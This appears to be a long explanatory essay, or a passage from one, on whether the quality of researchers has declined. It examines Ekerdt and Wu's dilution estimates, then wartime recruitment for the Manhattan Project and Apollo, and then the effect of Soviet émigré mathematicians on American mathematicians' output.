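Ekerdt and Wu call this loss transitional because average ability falls only while the share of workers in research is rising. If the share stayed at its 2021 level, average ability would stop falling but would not recover, remaining at about half its 1960 level.

They call fishing out and duplication permanent because both can continue at a constant share. They argue that pay can help separate these effects from dilution, since dilution changes the spread of researchers' earnings and a λ below 1 does not.

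The distinction matters for growth forecasts. If past TFP growth was steady, the idea production function implies that:

long-run growth = past TFP growth × labour force growth / past growth in researchers' total ability

The Ekerdt and Wu draft of November 2024 uses TFP growth of 1.5 per cent a year, future labour force growth of 1 per cent and past growth in the number of researchers of 2.6 per cent. If average ability had stayed constant, long-run growth would be 1.5 × 1 / 2.6, or about 0.58 per cent a year. But a fall in average ability of 48.9 per cent over 57 years is about 1.2 per cent a year, so researchers' total ability grew by about 1.4 per cent a year. Replacing 2.6 with this lower figure raises the forecast to 1.08 per cent, which is 1.85 times as high. The corrected forecast is still below 1.5 per cent because past growth depended partly on a rising share of workers in research.

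The correction also raises φ from −0.72 to 0.07, which would mean that past discoveries make new ones slightly easier to find rather than harder. This conclusion is fragile because it relies on the number of researchers growing by 2.6 per cent a year, whereas the sixfold rise over the period works out to 3.1 per cent. With 3.1 per cent in the formula, the correction raises long-run growth only about 1.6-fold, from 0.48 to 0.76 per cent, and φ stays negative at about −0.3. The July 2026 figures also imply a multiple of about 1.6, because they combine a larger fall in ability with faster growth in the number of researchers.

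### Why dividing by wages does not correct for dilution

Bloom and colleagues did try to allow for the quality of researchers. They divided spending on research and other intellectual property by the average wage of college-educated men, and called the result the effective number of researchers. Ekerdt and Wu show that this leaves the fall in average ability uncorrected, as in this invented example:

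| | 1960 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 600 |
| Average ability | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pay per unit of ability | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Average wage | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Total spending | $1 million | $60 million |
| Spending divided by average wage | 100 | 600 |
| Total ability | 100 | 300 |

The average wage in 2017 is only $100,000 because the average researcher has half a unit of ability. Dividing total spending on researchers by that wage gives the number of people, which doesn't reflect the loss of ability. To measure total ability, economists would have to divide by the $200,000 that employers pay for a full unit, but they cannot calculate that figure from the average wage unless they already know average ability.

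The method captures some differences in quality. If a company pays twice the average graduate's wage for someone twice as able, that person counts as two effective researchers. But the method misses any decline in the average graduate's ability, which accounts for almost all of the loss Ekerdt and Wu find. Their simple count of researchers has grown at a similar rate to Bloom and colleagues' effective number since 1960.

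### Test scores and patents

Test scores provide a check that does not depend on pay. Two national surveys followed young Americans from 1979 and from 1997 and recorded their scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which measures mathematical and verbal skills. Ekerdt and Wu found that scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores than those in the earlier one. Other workers' scores showed no such change.

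Most participants took the test before starting a career, so conditions in research cannot have lowered their scores. The result therefore supports the claim that a different mix of people now enters science. But it covers all scientists and engineers, many of whom do no research, and it doesn't include people who began their careers in the 1960s.

Ekerdt and Wu also compared inventors by the decade of their first American patent. They counted the citations each patent received in the ten years after it was granted, using only patents from the first ten years of an inventor's career. Compared with inventors who started in the 1980s, log citations were 0.14 lower for those who started in the 1990s, 0.36 lower for the 2000s and 0.57 lower (about 43 per cent fewer citations) for the 2010s. The 2010s gap hardly changes after allowing for the technology and the number of coauthors. Later inventors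 also had fewer breakthrough patents.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Ekerdt and Wu compare inventors who received patents in the same year, so the later entrants have less experience, as with PhD cohorts. If people become inventors at a steady rate, the difference in experience between one decade's entrants and the next averages about five years. Over three such steps, equally able groups would show a gap of 0.57 if inventors' average citations rose by just under 4 per cent with each year of experience. The average could rise that fast just because weaker inventors stop patenting, as weaker authors in *Publish or Perish* stop publishing.

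Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge this problem and point out that average experience is similar across the four groups, at 1.9 to 2.4 years. That doesn't solve the problem, because experience still differs within each year.

### The burden of knowledge

Another explanation for the patent results comes from the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the idea production function). In 2009 he argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to learn more before it can add anything new. Inventors respond by training for longer, specializing more narrowly and working in larger teams. Recent inventors might then achieve less in their first ten years even if they were as able as their predecessors.

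This burden would be a permanent cause of diminishing returns, because it grows as long as knowledge does. If it explains most of the decline in inventors' records, those records are no reason to raise growth forecasts. But it cannot explain the lower test scores. It could explain rising pay inequality if older researchers were still benefiting from past successes while younger ones struggled, but Ekerdt and Wu found a similar rise among researchers aged 35 or under.

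Records of the most successful inventors could help to distinguish dilution from a growing burden of knowledge, which the comparison of average citations cannot do. Dilution adds weaker people without making the best ones worse, so a larger cohort should contain at least as many outstanding inventors as a smaller one. A growing burden of knowledge would hold back the best inventors too.

### What the estimate depends on

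Expanding a workforce does not always lower its average ability, even when workers choose their own jobs. Shu (*Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services*, American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics, 2026) found that Americans who moved out of manufacturing earned more than incumbents in professional services, but less than incumbents in education, health and public services. The estimated effect of selection on productivity growth in professional services is therefore 10 percentage points higher in Shu's model than in a conventional one.

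Ekerdt and Wu ran the equivalent check for research and found that movers earned less than stayers. But everyone in their sample already had a degree, whereas the model attributes the fall in ability to people who would not have gone to college in 1960, so comparing movers with stayers cannot show how those people compare with other researchers. The pay gaps between movers and stayers also have little effect on the result, which is more than ten times as sensitive to either figure for rising pay inequality as to either pay gap.

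The model attributes the entire rise in graduates' pay inequality to selection, although new technology or changes in how companies set pay could have contributed. If selection caused only half of the rise, the model's formulas would give a fall in ability about ten percentage points smaller. The difference is not larger because halving the variance of ability reduces its standard deviation by only 29 per cent.

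A more important assumption is that people go to college strictly in order of general ability. Family income also affected who went to college in 1960, so some people who did not go must have been as able as those who did. Ekerdt and Wu assume that selection into college is positive and use the data only to estimate its strength.

Other estimates of that strength vary. Carneiro and Lee estimated that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 30 per cent higher if their average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000, and Ekerdt and Wu got 32 per cent from their own model. *Student Abilities During the Expansion of U.S. Education, 1950-2000* found that falling ability lowered wages at a given level of schooling by 31 to 58 percentage points. But *The Expansion of College Education in the United States*, which compared birth cohorts in the censuses from 1940 to 1990, found only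 weak evidence that men from more educated cohorts earned a smaller premium for their degrees.

The lognormal assumption matters because the data on job changers cover only 2010 to 2015, and the model has to extend the pattern back to 1960. Many similar models use Fréchet or Pareto distributions, which cannot be used to measure the strength of selection because they fix it in advance. The power-law formula for recruiting from the top gives a rough idea of how much the distribution's shape matters. When graduates rose from 10.5 to 37 per cent of workers, graduates' average general ability would have fallen by 47 per cent with an α of 2, or by 34 per cent with an α of 3.

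Pay is also an imperfect measure of research ability. Much of the value of a discovery goes to people other than the discoverer, and surveys often record very high incomes only as above some limit. Both would make researchers look more alike in ability than they are. The pay figures in the July 2026 supplement also leave out people who worked 48 hours a week or more, which probably excludes many of the most committed researchers. But pay can also differ between equally able people because of seniority, location or bargaining.

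Women and immigrants might have made up for some of the loss. Figures in the Ekerdt and Wu supplement imply that women's share of researchers rose from 9 to 33 per cent between 1960 and 2021, and immigrants' share from 13 to 31 per cent between 1970 and 2021. As an extreme case, Ekerdt and Wu assumed that all differences between groups in pay and in entry to research reflected ability. Under that assumption, allowing for sex and race hardly changed the estimate, which became 53.1 per cent. Allowing for immigration reduced the fall since 1970 from 37.6 to 31.7 per cent, but it implied that immigrants were 85 per cent more able than American-born workers, which Ekerdt and Wu consider implausible. Immigration therefore probably offset no more than about a sixth of the fall since 1970.

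## Recruitment for the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Ekerdt and Wu estimate a fall in ability over six decades. The Manhattan Project and Apollo hired much faster. The Manhattan Project had few employees in late 1942 and about 125,000 by June 1944. Apollo was the main reason that NASA and its contractors grew from about 47,000 workers in 1960 to 410,000 in 1965.

No study appears to have measured how able the marginal recruits were in either project. The available evidence comes from headcounts, recruitment records, dismissals and managers' complaints.

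### Scientists were a small part of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan District, the army organization that ran the project, published monthly employment figures for its contractors in its personnel history. The figures separate construction workers from people in operations and research.

| Month | Construction | Operations and research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1944 (peak) | 84,547 | 40,763 | 125,310 |
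| December 1944 | 46,726 | 61,449 | 108,175 |
| May 1945 | 34,815 | 68,928 | 103,743 |
| August 1945 | 25,903 | 62,490 | 88,393 |
| December 1945 | 8,153 | 46,564 | 54,717 |
| December 1946 | 3,003 | 38,057 | 41,060 |

Many more people passed through the Manhattan Project than worked on it at any one time. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that building the bombs by August 1945 took about 485,000 hires, because so many workers left and had to be replaced.

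Most people in the operations and research column worked in factories. The Tennessee Eastman Corporation employed 22,500 people at its uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 1945, more than a third of the column's total for that month. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand contractor employees, and its founders had planned for only about 100 scientists. Using the project's total headcount to measure research labour would therefore greatly overstate how much research labour grew.

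### Physicists from universities and war laboratories

Los Alamos opened in spring 1943 under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) lists its first scientists and their previous employers. The core of the group had already worked on the bomb under Oppenheimer at the universities of California, Minnesota and Wisconsin, and at Stanford and Purdue. Others came from Princeton, the project's Chicago laboratory and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, a centre of radar research that Robert Bacher and Hans Bethe left to join Los Alamos.

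Whole teams moved to Los Alamos and brought equipment with them. The Wisconsin group arrived with two particle accelerators. The Princeton group went to Harvard to learn to run Harvard's cyclotron, another kind of accelerator, then took it apart and shipped it to New Mexico. Los Alamos could therefore begin experiments much sooner than a laboratory that had to buy its equipment and introduce its staff to each other.

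Most of the country's scientists were already doing other war work, so nearly every recruit came from another employer. James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, helped arrange releases. Chemical companies gave up key staff when the Manhattan District told them the work was vital. The War Manpower Commission could release an employee over a company's objection if the District insisted that he would contribute more to the war by moving. DuPont and Tennessee Eastman, which ran two of the largest sites, transferred many of their own senior engineers.

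According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, security rules allowed recruiters to describe the work only to scientists, who could see why it mattered. Technicians and administrators had to accept an isolated posting without knowing its purpose. Hawkins and colleagues report that these posts were the hardest to fill, so any lowering of standards probably began with the support staff.

Many of the leading physicists on the Manhattan Project were refugees. Hans Bethe, Felix Bloch, Emilio Segrè, Edward Teller and Victor Weisskopf had all left Europe as the Nazis and their allies took control, and so had Enrico Fermi, who joined Los Alamos later. Their arrival in the 1930s had enlarged the pool of American physicists without any need to recruit less able people.

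From December 1943, a British mission added 19 resident specialists, among them seven experimental nuclear physicists, five theorists and five experts on explosives. Some of them, including Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, were refugees too.

These later recruits brought skills that the existing staff lacked. Most of the staff were nuclear physicists with little experience of fluids and shock waves, whose behavior they had to understand to compress a bomb's core with explosives. Hawkins and colleagues credit much of the laboratory's physical insight into this problem to two consultants, the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor and the mathematician John von Neumann. A model that ranks candidates on a single scale of ability cannot capture this, because it leaves out the skills that a team already has.

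### Recent graduates and soldiers

The District argued that its problems were so new that, apart from a few professors, only recent graduates could have studied them. If so, the youngest recruits were among the best qualified. But the District made this argument while explaining why it kept young men out of the armed forces, so it had a reason to stress their value. Between January and May 1944, it obtained exceptions for 566 scientists under 22.

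From May 1943 the army could also assign drafted scientists and technicians to the project through a new unit, the Special Engineer Detachment. Some of them had already worked on the project. The District lists 209 essential employees whom it did not protect from the draft and who later returned to their old jobs as soldiers or army reservists.

To find other recruits, officers searched a national register of scientists, asked colleges for the names of graduates in the army and interviewed soldiers whom the Army Specialized Training Program had sent to university. In one of the program's classes at the University of Maryland, nine of the 30 soldiers who graduated in mechanical engineering joined the project, according to the Nuclear Museum. By August 1945, the District had individually selected more than 3,500 technical soldiers.

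The detachment at Los Alamos grew from nearly 475 men at the end of 1943 to 1,823 in 1945, according to *Scientists in uniform*. Most were engineers, but only about 29 per cent, or roughly 530 men, had degrees. Spivey (2025) gives the same percentage in *Engineers behind the Manhattan Project*.

This is weak evidence of low ability, since the army had drafted many students before they could finish their courses. Soldiers generally needed at least 115 on the army's classification test to enter the training programme. The average score was 100, and roughly the top quarter of soldiers scored 115 or higher. Oppenheimer's first recruits had met a much higher standard, but the soldiers were mostly there to do different work.

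### NASA and its contractors

NASA relied on private companies for most of its growth. These approximate figures cover all its programmes, of which Apollo was by far the largest.

| Year | NASA employees | Contractors' employees |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10,000 | 37,000 |
| 1961 | 17,000 | 58,000 |
| 1962 | 22,000 | 116,000 |
| 1963 | 28,000 | 218,000 |
| 1964 | 32,000 | 347,000 |
| 1965 | 33,000 | 377,000 |
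| 1966 | 34,000 | 360,000 |

Scientists and engineers made up less than half of both groups. The rest included technicians, machinists and office staff.

NASA and its contractors could add staff without bringing new people into the profession. In July 1960 the army handed over Wernher von Braun's rocket team, with more than 4,000 employees, to NASA. The transfer accounts for over half of the agency's growth in staff between 1960 and 1961. Contractors such as North American Aviation and Grumman could move engineers from their aircraft and missile work.

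NASA also recruited engineers from a cancelled project abroad. In February 1959 the Canadian government cancelled the Arrow, an advanced fighter aircraft, and its manufacturer, Avro Canada, dismissed about 14,000 people. NASA hired about 25 of Avro's engineers that spring and a few more later. James Chamberlin, who had led the Arrow's technical design, became head of engineering in the group responsible for the first American crewed spacecraft. Owen Maynard went on to work on the Apollo lunar module, and John Hodge became a flight director. These engineers had lost their jobs because of a political decision, so their being available was not evidence of low ability.

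Mission control, which directed flights from Houston, hired many people straight from college. The average age of its staff during Apollo 11, the first Moon landing, was about 28. NASA could not have hired experienced controllers, because hardly anyone had done the job before.

NASA trained the newcomers with realistic simulations. In one, a few weeks before Apollo 11, the guidance officer Steve Bales called off a landing because of a computer alarm that turned out to be harmless. The controllers then worked out how to respond to every such alarm, and Jack Garman, a 24-year-old engineer, listed the responses. When similar alarms sounded during the real descent, Garman and Bales, who was 26, quickly judged that the landing could continue.

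NASA began funding doctoral students in 1962, with 100 students at ten universities, and eventually supported several thousand. But its grants ran for up to three years, so most of the first students would have graduated in 1965 or later, when the contractor workforce had already reached its peak. In Machlup's terms, Apollo had to recruit in the short run, from people already trained, and the new PhDs could only help to replace them. The test scores of people who earned doctorates after Sputnik do not show which of them worked on space, so they cannot supply the missing evidence on NASA's recruits.

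### Dismissals, pay and managers' complaints

The Manhattan District recorded why workers left. The last column of this table is calculated from the District's figures and those Wellerstein gives, assuming that everyone who left had either resigned or lost their job.

| Workforce | Share leaving each month | Resignations per dismissal | Dismissals for unsatisfactory work | Share of workforce dismissed for unsatisfactory work each month |
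|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction at Hanford, April–June 1944 | 20% | 3 | 24% | 1.2% |
| Construction at Oak Ridge, February–April 1944 | 17% | 2 | 28% | 1.6% |
| Tennessee Eastman, January–March 1945 | 6.6% | 1.3 | 23% | 0.7% |

Most of the other dismissals were for absenteeism. Resignations had more to do with illness, family and living conditions than with the work. This high turnover is therefore weak evidence about ability, and managers short of labour may have kept weak workers they would have dismissed in peacetime. The figures also cover builders and plant operators, not the physicists.

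Pay is better evidence about the scientists. The Manhattan District believed university researchers had received the largest salary increases of any of its employees. It thought some of their demands were excessive, but paid because the project could not succeed without these researchers. Its usual salary limit was $9,000, but it also approved about 150 salaries between $9,000 and $26,500 for design engineers, industrial specialists and managers. An employer that can pay this much does not have to accept weaker candidates when good ones become scarce. The shortage then raises the cost of the research but does not change average ability.

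NASA's clearest complaint was about North American Aviation, the contractor building the command module and one stage of the Saturn V rocket. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, led a review of the company. The reviewers criticized late deliveries and poor workmanship, and NASA's managers concluded that the company had too many people on the job and would do it better with fewer. If they were right, the last people hired were reducing output. That could happen even if the newcomers were as able as everyone else, because good engineers in a badly organized company can lose time waiting for each other's decisions.

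### How a project can grow without visible dilution

A project that hires able people from other employers can expand without lowering the average quality of its own staff. Suppose a university has ten physicists, of whom the best produces ten results a year, the next nine, and so on down to one. A new project hires the best five, who average eight. The university replaces them with five marginal entrants who produce one result each, and its average falls from 5.5 to two. The average across all physicists falls from 5.5 to four, but the project's managers see no decline because the marginal entrants all work at the university.

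During the war, many departments could not find replacements at all. Some research and teaching therefore went undone, a loss that would not appear in any comparison of researchers' ability.

Both projects also gave less experienced people work that suited them. If a physicist spends half of each week on routine measurements, a technician who takes over the measurements frees that time for research. Even a technician with no talent for research can therefore increase research output. Machlup expected higher pay to attract this kind of assistance.

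Los Alamos explicitly classed people with scientific degrees or equivalent training as staff members, who could attend a weekly meeting about the whole programme. Other employees worked on narrower tasks. A laboratory organized this way can add hundreds of technicians without changing who makes the scientific decisions.

For some tasks, research ability may even have been a disadvantage. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who headed the Manhattan District, described in his memoir *The Road to Trinity* a contest at Oak Ridge between physicists and young women whom Tennessee Eastman had recruited locally. Both groups operated calutrons, the machines that separated uranium isotopes, and the women produced more. The usual explanation is that the women followed their instructions, whereas the physicists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations. The physicists would have scored far higher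 on a test of research ability, but the plant did not need research at that point.

Clear goals made this division of labour easier. Managers knew what the bomb or the spacecraft had to do, so they could break the work into parts and test each one. A university department that has to find its own research problems cannot delegate as much.

A fixed goal also makes a decline in recruit quality harder to detect. The bombs worked and the astronauts returned, which shows that the staff were good enough, but not that later recruits were as good on average as early ones. If later recruits were weaker, the projects could have compensated by spending more money, hiring more people or checking work more often. The published records of both projects contain no comparison of early and late recruits doing the same job.

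### What other work lost

The Manhattan Project took some of its people and equipment from other war research. MIT's radar laboratory lost Bethe and Bacher, and Harvard lost its cyclotron. Britain had many of its physicists on other urgent work and could run only a limited bomb programme of its own. Hawkins and colleagues describe Britain's decision to send scientists to America as a sacrifice.

The war also interrupted the training of future researchers. Vannevar Bush, who directed the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, estimated in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) that about 150,000 students had missed out on bachelor's degrees in science and technology. He expected a shortfall of about 17,000 advanced degrees by 1955. The draft caused most of these losses, but the Manhattan Project gave technical work to some young scientists who would otherwise have become ordinary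 soldiers.

Officials and scientists had similar worries about the space programme. In his economic report of January 1963, President Kennedy acknowledged that defence and space projects had limited the supply of scientists and engineers to civilian industry. Later that year Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, told a Senate committee that the diversion of talent into space would damage almost every other field. Neither Kennedy nor Abelson could measure the loss. Some of it was temporary, since NASA's contractor workforce had fallen to about half its peak by 1969, but engineers who spent the 1960s on rockets did not necessarily return to their earlier work.

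Moving researchers can also have lasting benefits. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the contracts that Bush's office gave to companies and universities for radar, medicines and early atomic research. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), they found that places and technologies with more wartime funding went on to produce more patents, and that the effect lasted until at least the 1970s. Wartime research also shifted American invention as a whole towards the technologies the office had funded.

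These results suggest that concentrating able people in a few places helped create new centres of research. They do not show how much the country gained overall, because Gross and Sampat compare places that received more money with places that received less. If a well-funded laboratory recruited its best physicists from a university in another state, patenting might rise around the laboratory and fall around the university. Both changes would increase the estimated benefit of the funding.

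## Soviet mathematicians in the United States after 1992

Several hundred mathematicians moved to the United States when the Soviet Union collapsed. Their ability can be judged from surviving records, unlike that of the later recruits to the Manhattan Project and Apollo. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that the newcomers had published far more than the average American mathematician. Yet total output was close to what the Americans would probably have produced on their own. Dilution cannot explain this, because the newcomers were better than the existing researchers.

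### Two separate schools of mathematics

From the 1920s, Soviet authorities restricted mathematicians' travel, letters and access to foreign publications. In 1936 a press campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals, among other offences. From then on, Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals. American organizations began translating Soviet scientific journals in 1949, but American mathematicians seldom cited them.

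Soviet and American mathematicians developed different strengths. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school at Moscow State University that led the world in probability and related subjects, while John Milnor at Princeton and Raoul Bott at Harvard did something similar for topology. In the late 1980s Americans published about three times as many mathematics papers as Soviet authors, but the ratio varied by field. There were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics.

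Hardly anyone expected the Soviet system to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind.

Once the restrictions ended, Soviet ideas spread quickly. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he had asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. The share that went to papers from before the collapse also rose, to about 40 per cent above its earlier trend.

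### How able the émigrés were

Borjas and Doran count 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated. About 30 per cent of the emigrants settled in the United States and 12 per cent in Israel.

| Group | Number | Papers, 1978–1991 | Papers, 1992–2008 | Citations to the 1992–2008 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 29,392 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 34 |
| Émigrés to the United States | 336 | 17.8 | 27.2 | 177 |
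| Émigrés to other countries | 715 | 14.6 | 28.8 | 110 |
| Soviet mathematicians who stayed | 11,173 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 13 |

The table exaggerates the émigrés' advantage. Borjas and Doran identify émigrés by the addresses on papers published after 1992, so everyone they count as an émigré was still publishing. The American group includes people who had retired or left research, and its median member published one paper between 1992 and 2008. Still, elite American institutions hired many of them, which suggests the émigrés were well above average.

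Borjas and Doran calculate in a later paper, *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), that the émigrés increased the number of mathematicians in the United States by only 1.1 per cent. But the émigrés' earlier papers equalled 3.4 per cent of American output.

### Comparing Americans by field

Because much else changed around 1992, Borjas and Doran compared Americans who worked in Soviet-style fields with Americans who did not, rather than comparing American output before and after the émigrés arrived. By their count, émigrés came to write about 12 per cent of American papers in the ten most Soviet-style fields, but less than 4 per cent in the ten most American ones.

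Their simplest measure of overlap is a correlation. They split mathematics into 63 fields and asked whether the fields in which a person had published most before 1990 were also the fields in which Soviet authors had published most. Avner Friedman, who had 290 papers, scored 0.63. Frank Harary, who had 416, scored −0.04. They then estimated this equation for each person and year:

papers = personal average + effect of the year + effect of experience + θ × overlap (from 1992 only)

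The personal average accounts for some people always publishing more than others, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected everyone. Suppose mathematicians with no overlap went from 0.50 papers a year to 0.45, while those with an overlap of 1 went from 0.60 to 0.42. Output would have fallen by 0.05 in the first group and 0.18 in the second, so θ would be −0.13. If Soviet ideas had helped Americans more than Soviet competition hurt them, θ would be positive.

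This method assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths if the émigrés had not come. Before 1990, output was rising slightly among the Americans with the most overlap and falling slightly among those with the least. After 1990, it dropped steeply in the high-overlap group. The result also holds when Borjas and Doran account for year-to-year changes in each field, so a loss of interest in Soviet-style topics after the Cold War does not explain it.

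### Lost papers and shortened careers

The estimate of θ was −0.133 papers a year. An American with complete overlap would therefore have lost more than two papers over the 17 years to 2008, relative to one with no overlap. That is about a third of what the average American published. The average American thesis adviser had an overlap of only 0.09, which implies a loss of 0.2 papers, or 3 per cent, so the losses fell mostly on a minority. On most measures, they were at least as large after 2000 as in the 1990s.

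The quality of the work also fell, at least as measured by citations. Among the quarter of Americans with the most overlap, the number of papers in the most-cited 10 per cent worldwide fell by about 18 per cent (a coefficient of −0.204 in logarithms). The number in the most-cited 5 per cent fell by about 15 per cent, and the estimate for the top 1 per cent was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. High-overlap Americans who wrote papers with émigrés had no such decline, but no increase either. They may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with.

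Young mathematicians suffered most. After 1992, complete overlap with Soviet research fields raised the rate at which mathematicians stopped publishing by about 50 per cent, compared with no overlap. It tripled the rate among those in their first ten years of publishing but had no clear effect among more experienced mathematicians. People looking for a first job also struggled. In 1991–92, citizens of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 per cent of newly hired mathematics faculty, and unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs reached 12 per cent.

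Overlap also made Americans more likely to change institutions, by 17 percentage points for complete overlap compared with none. Working at an institution that hired an émigré added another 5 points, or about 10 for younger people.

The evidence that mathematicians who left institutions that hired émigrés went to worse ones is weaker than it looks. On average, they went to institutions that published 91 per cent fewer papers than the destinations of comparable movers, relative to where each had started. But Borjas and Doran did not adjust this comparison for the output of the institution people left. Elite institutions did much of the hiring, and people who leave an elite institution usually move down whether or not it hired an émigré. Among movers, overlap with Soviet research had no statistically clear effect on the output of the new institution.

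### Students of the émigrés and of their competitors

The émigrés also trained students, who went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. After 1992, students whose American adviser's research overlapped completely with Soviet research published about 0.4 fewer papers a year than students whose adviser's research had no overlap.

Only 3 per cent of students had an émigré adviser, so their gain raised the average by 0.007 papers a year. The other 97 per cent had American advisers with an average overlap of 0.09, and the corresponding loss was 0.038 papers a year, more than five times the gain.

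Good students may have avoided advisers whose careers were in trouble, which would exaggerate the harm. When Borjas and Doran compare students of the same adviser before and after 1992, the effect of complete overlap shrinks from about 0.4 papers a year to 0.18, with a margin of error that includes zero. At 0.18, the average loss would be only about twice the gain.

### Whether total output grew

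Borjas and Doran estimated what Americans would have published without the influx. They used data from before 1992 to work out how output changes over a career, then projected each person's output forward. The table compares these projections with the number of papers published per year from 1992 to 1999.

| Group | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Americans with most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 | −21% |
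| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +2% |
| Quarter with least overlap | 901 | 1,253 | +39% |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | −6% |
| Americans and émigrés together | 9,482 | 9,246 | −2% |

Total output was slightly below the prediction. It would have been 4 per cent above if the émigrés' 371 papers a year had simply been added to the Americans' expected output.

A second projection, to 2008, uses the main equation without the effect of overlap after 1992. Americans then publish only 149 fewer papers a year than predicted, while émigrés add 433, so the total is about 4 per cent above the prediction. Each émigré paper would have displaced 1.6 American papers according to the first projection and 0.3 according to the second. The second estimate's margin of error includes both no displacement and complete displacement. The first is also questionable, because that projection was badly wrong about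 the Americans with least overlap. The conclusion that émigrés roughly replaced what Americans lost is therefore reasonable but imprecise.

Citations give a similar answer. The combined total was nearly 4 per cent above the prediction, well within the margin of error.

The missing papers might have been less interesting than the ones that replaced them. Borjas and Doran point out that a correct proof stays correct, so even a minor unpublished theorem could have become the basis of a more important one.

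The Soviet émigrés were highly productive, and many of the people who stopped publishing were young Americans with few papers, so the average ability of working mathematicians may well have risen. Someone who looked only at headcount and total output could wrongly conclude that the new recruits were weak.

### Competition for jobs and for journal pages

Borjas and Doran think the newcomers took posts and journal pages that Americans would otherwise have filled. The number of posts barely changed. Mathematics departments that awarded PhDs had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, while the number in the leading departments fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Federal funding for university research in mathematics declined slightly in real terms during the 1990s. Arthur Jaffe, who chaired Harvard's mathematics department, and the university's president asked 54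 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all of them refused.

Comparing countries helps separate competition for jobs from competition for journal pages, because émigrés compete for jobs mainly in the country where they live, while Soviet papers can compete for pages anywhere. Borjas and Doran therefore estimated θ separately for 26 countries to check whether losses were larger where more émigrés had settled, and where local mathematicians shared more of their journals with foreigners.

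The figures below use an index of similarity to measure overlap. The index is 1 if a person's papers are spread across fields exactly as Soviet papers were, and 0 if the two have no field in common. Few people come close to 1, so the estimates of θ are much larger in magnitude than the earlier −0.133. The second column gives the émigrés' citations in the late 1980s as a percentage of those of the country's own mathematicians.

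| Country | Émigrés' relative size | Journal connection index | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.7% | 0.20 | −1.45 |
| France | 3.1% | 0.13 | −0.92 |
| United Kingdom | 2.8% | 0.13 | −0.98 |
| Germany | 1.7% | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| India | 0.5% | 0.13 | −1.30 |
| Japan | 0.5% | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| China | 0% | 0.13 | 0.85 |

Britain and Japan were equally connected to foreign journals, but Britain received 78 émigrés and Japan received seven. The output of mathematicians in Soviet-style fields fell in Britain and showed no clear change in Japan, which suggests that competition for jobs mattered. India is an exception, because it received only eight émigrés but had large losses in output.

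Émigré numbers and journal connections together explain about 80 per cent of the variation in θ across the ten countries with the most mathematicians, when overlap is measured by the index of similarity. Ten countries are very few for such a test, and the figure falls to 37 per cent across all 26. Borjas and Doran also find that closer journal connections go with clearly larger losses when they measure overlap by the correlation, but not when they use the index of similarity. The evidence for competition over journal pages is therefore weaker than the evidence for competition over jobs.

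### The mathematicians who stayed behind

If newcomers crowd out people in their own fields, departures should help the people who remain. Borjas and Doran tested this in *Which Peers Matter?* (2015) by studying the mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union.

The fields that lost the most people may have differed from others in ways that also affected output. To address this, Borjas and Doran relied on Jewish mathematicians having extra reasons to leave, including Soviet antisemitism and automatic citizenship in Israel. They identified likely Jewish mathematicians by surname and found that 17 per cent of them emigrated, compared with 8 per cent of others. They could then use the share of each field's papers written by mathematicians with Jewish surnames to predict how many people the field would lose.

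Soviet mathematicians who stayed published about 7 per cent more papers for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of their competitors who left. They also published more in about 40 leading international journals, so the gain did not come only from space that the emigrants left in Russian journals. Borjas and Doran suggest that the departures also freed research posts, funds and students.

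Losing coauthors to emigration made no clear difference to the average mathematician, but for the 5 per cent with the best coauthors, output fell by about 8 per cent for every tenth of their coauthors who emigrated. Their output fell even when counting only papers without an émigré coauthor. Fabian Waldinger found a similar contrast in Nazi Germany, where doctoral students suffered when leading scientists left but the scientists' departmental colleagues did not.

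These results support crowding out, but they also show that able researchers can make others more productive by working with them. According to a VoxEU column about the paper, collaboration could turn competition for scarce resources into greater total output. In the United States, however, only 2.8 per cent of existing mathematicians ever wrote a paper with an émigré.

### Changing fields and learning Soviet mathematics

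Some of the lost output may be due to the time Americans spent learning new subjects. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran followed Americans whose first paper was in one of the ten fields most popular in the Soviet Union. The share of this group's later papers that were in other fields was between 30 and 35 per cent in the 1980s and about 50 per cent by 2005. The most prolific 1 per cent or so were no more likely to leave than before.

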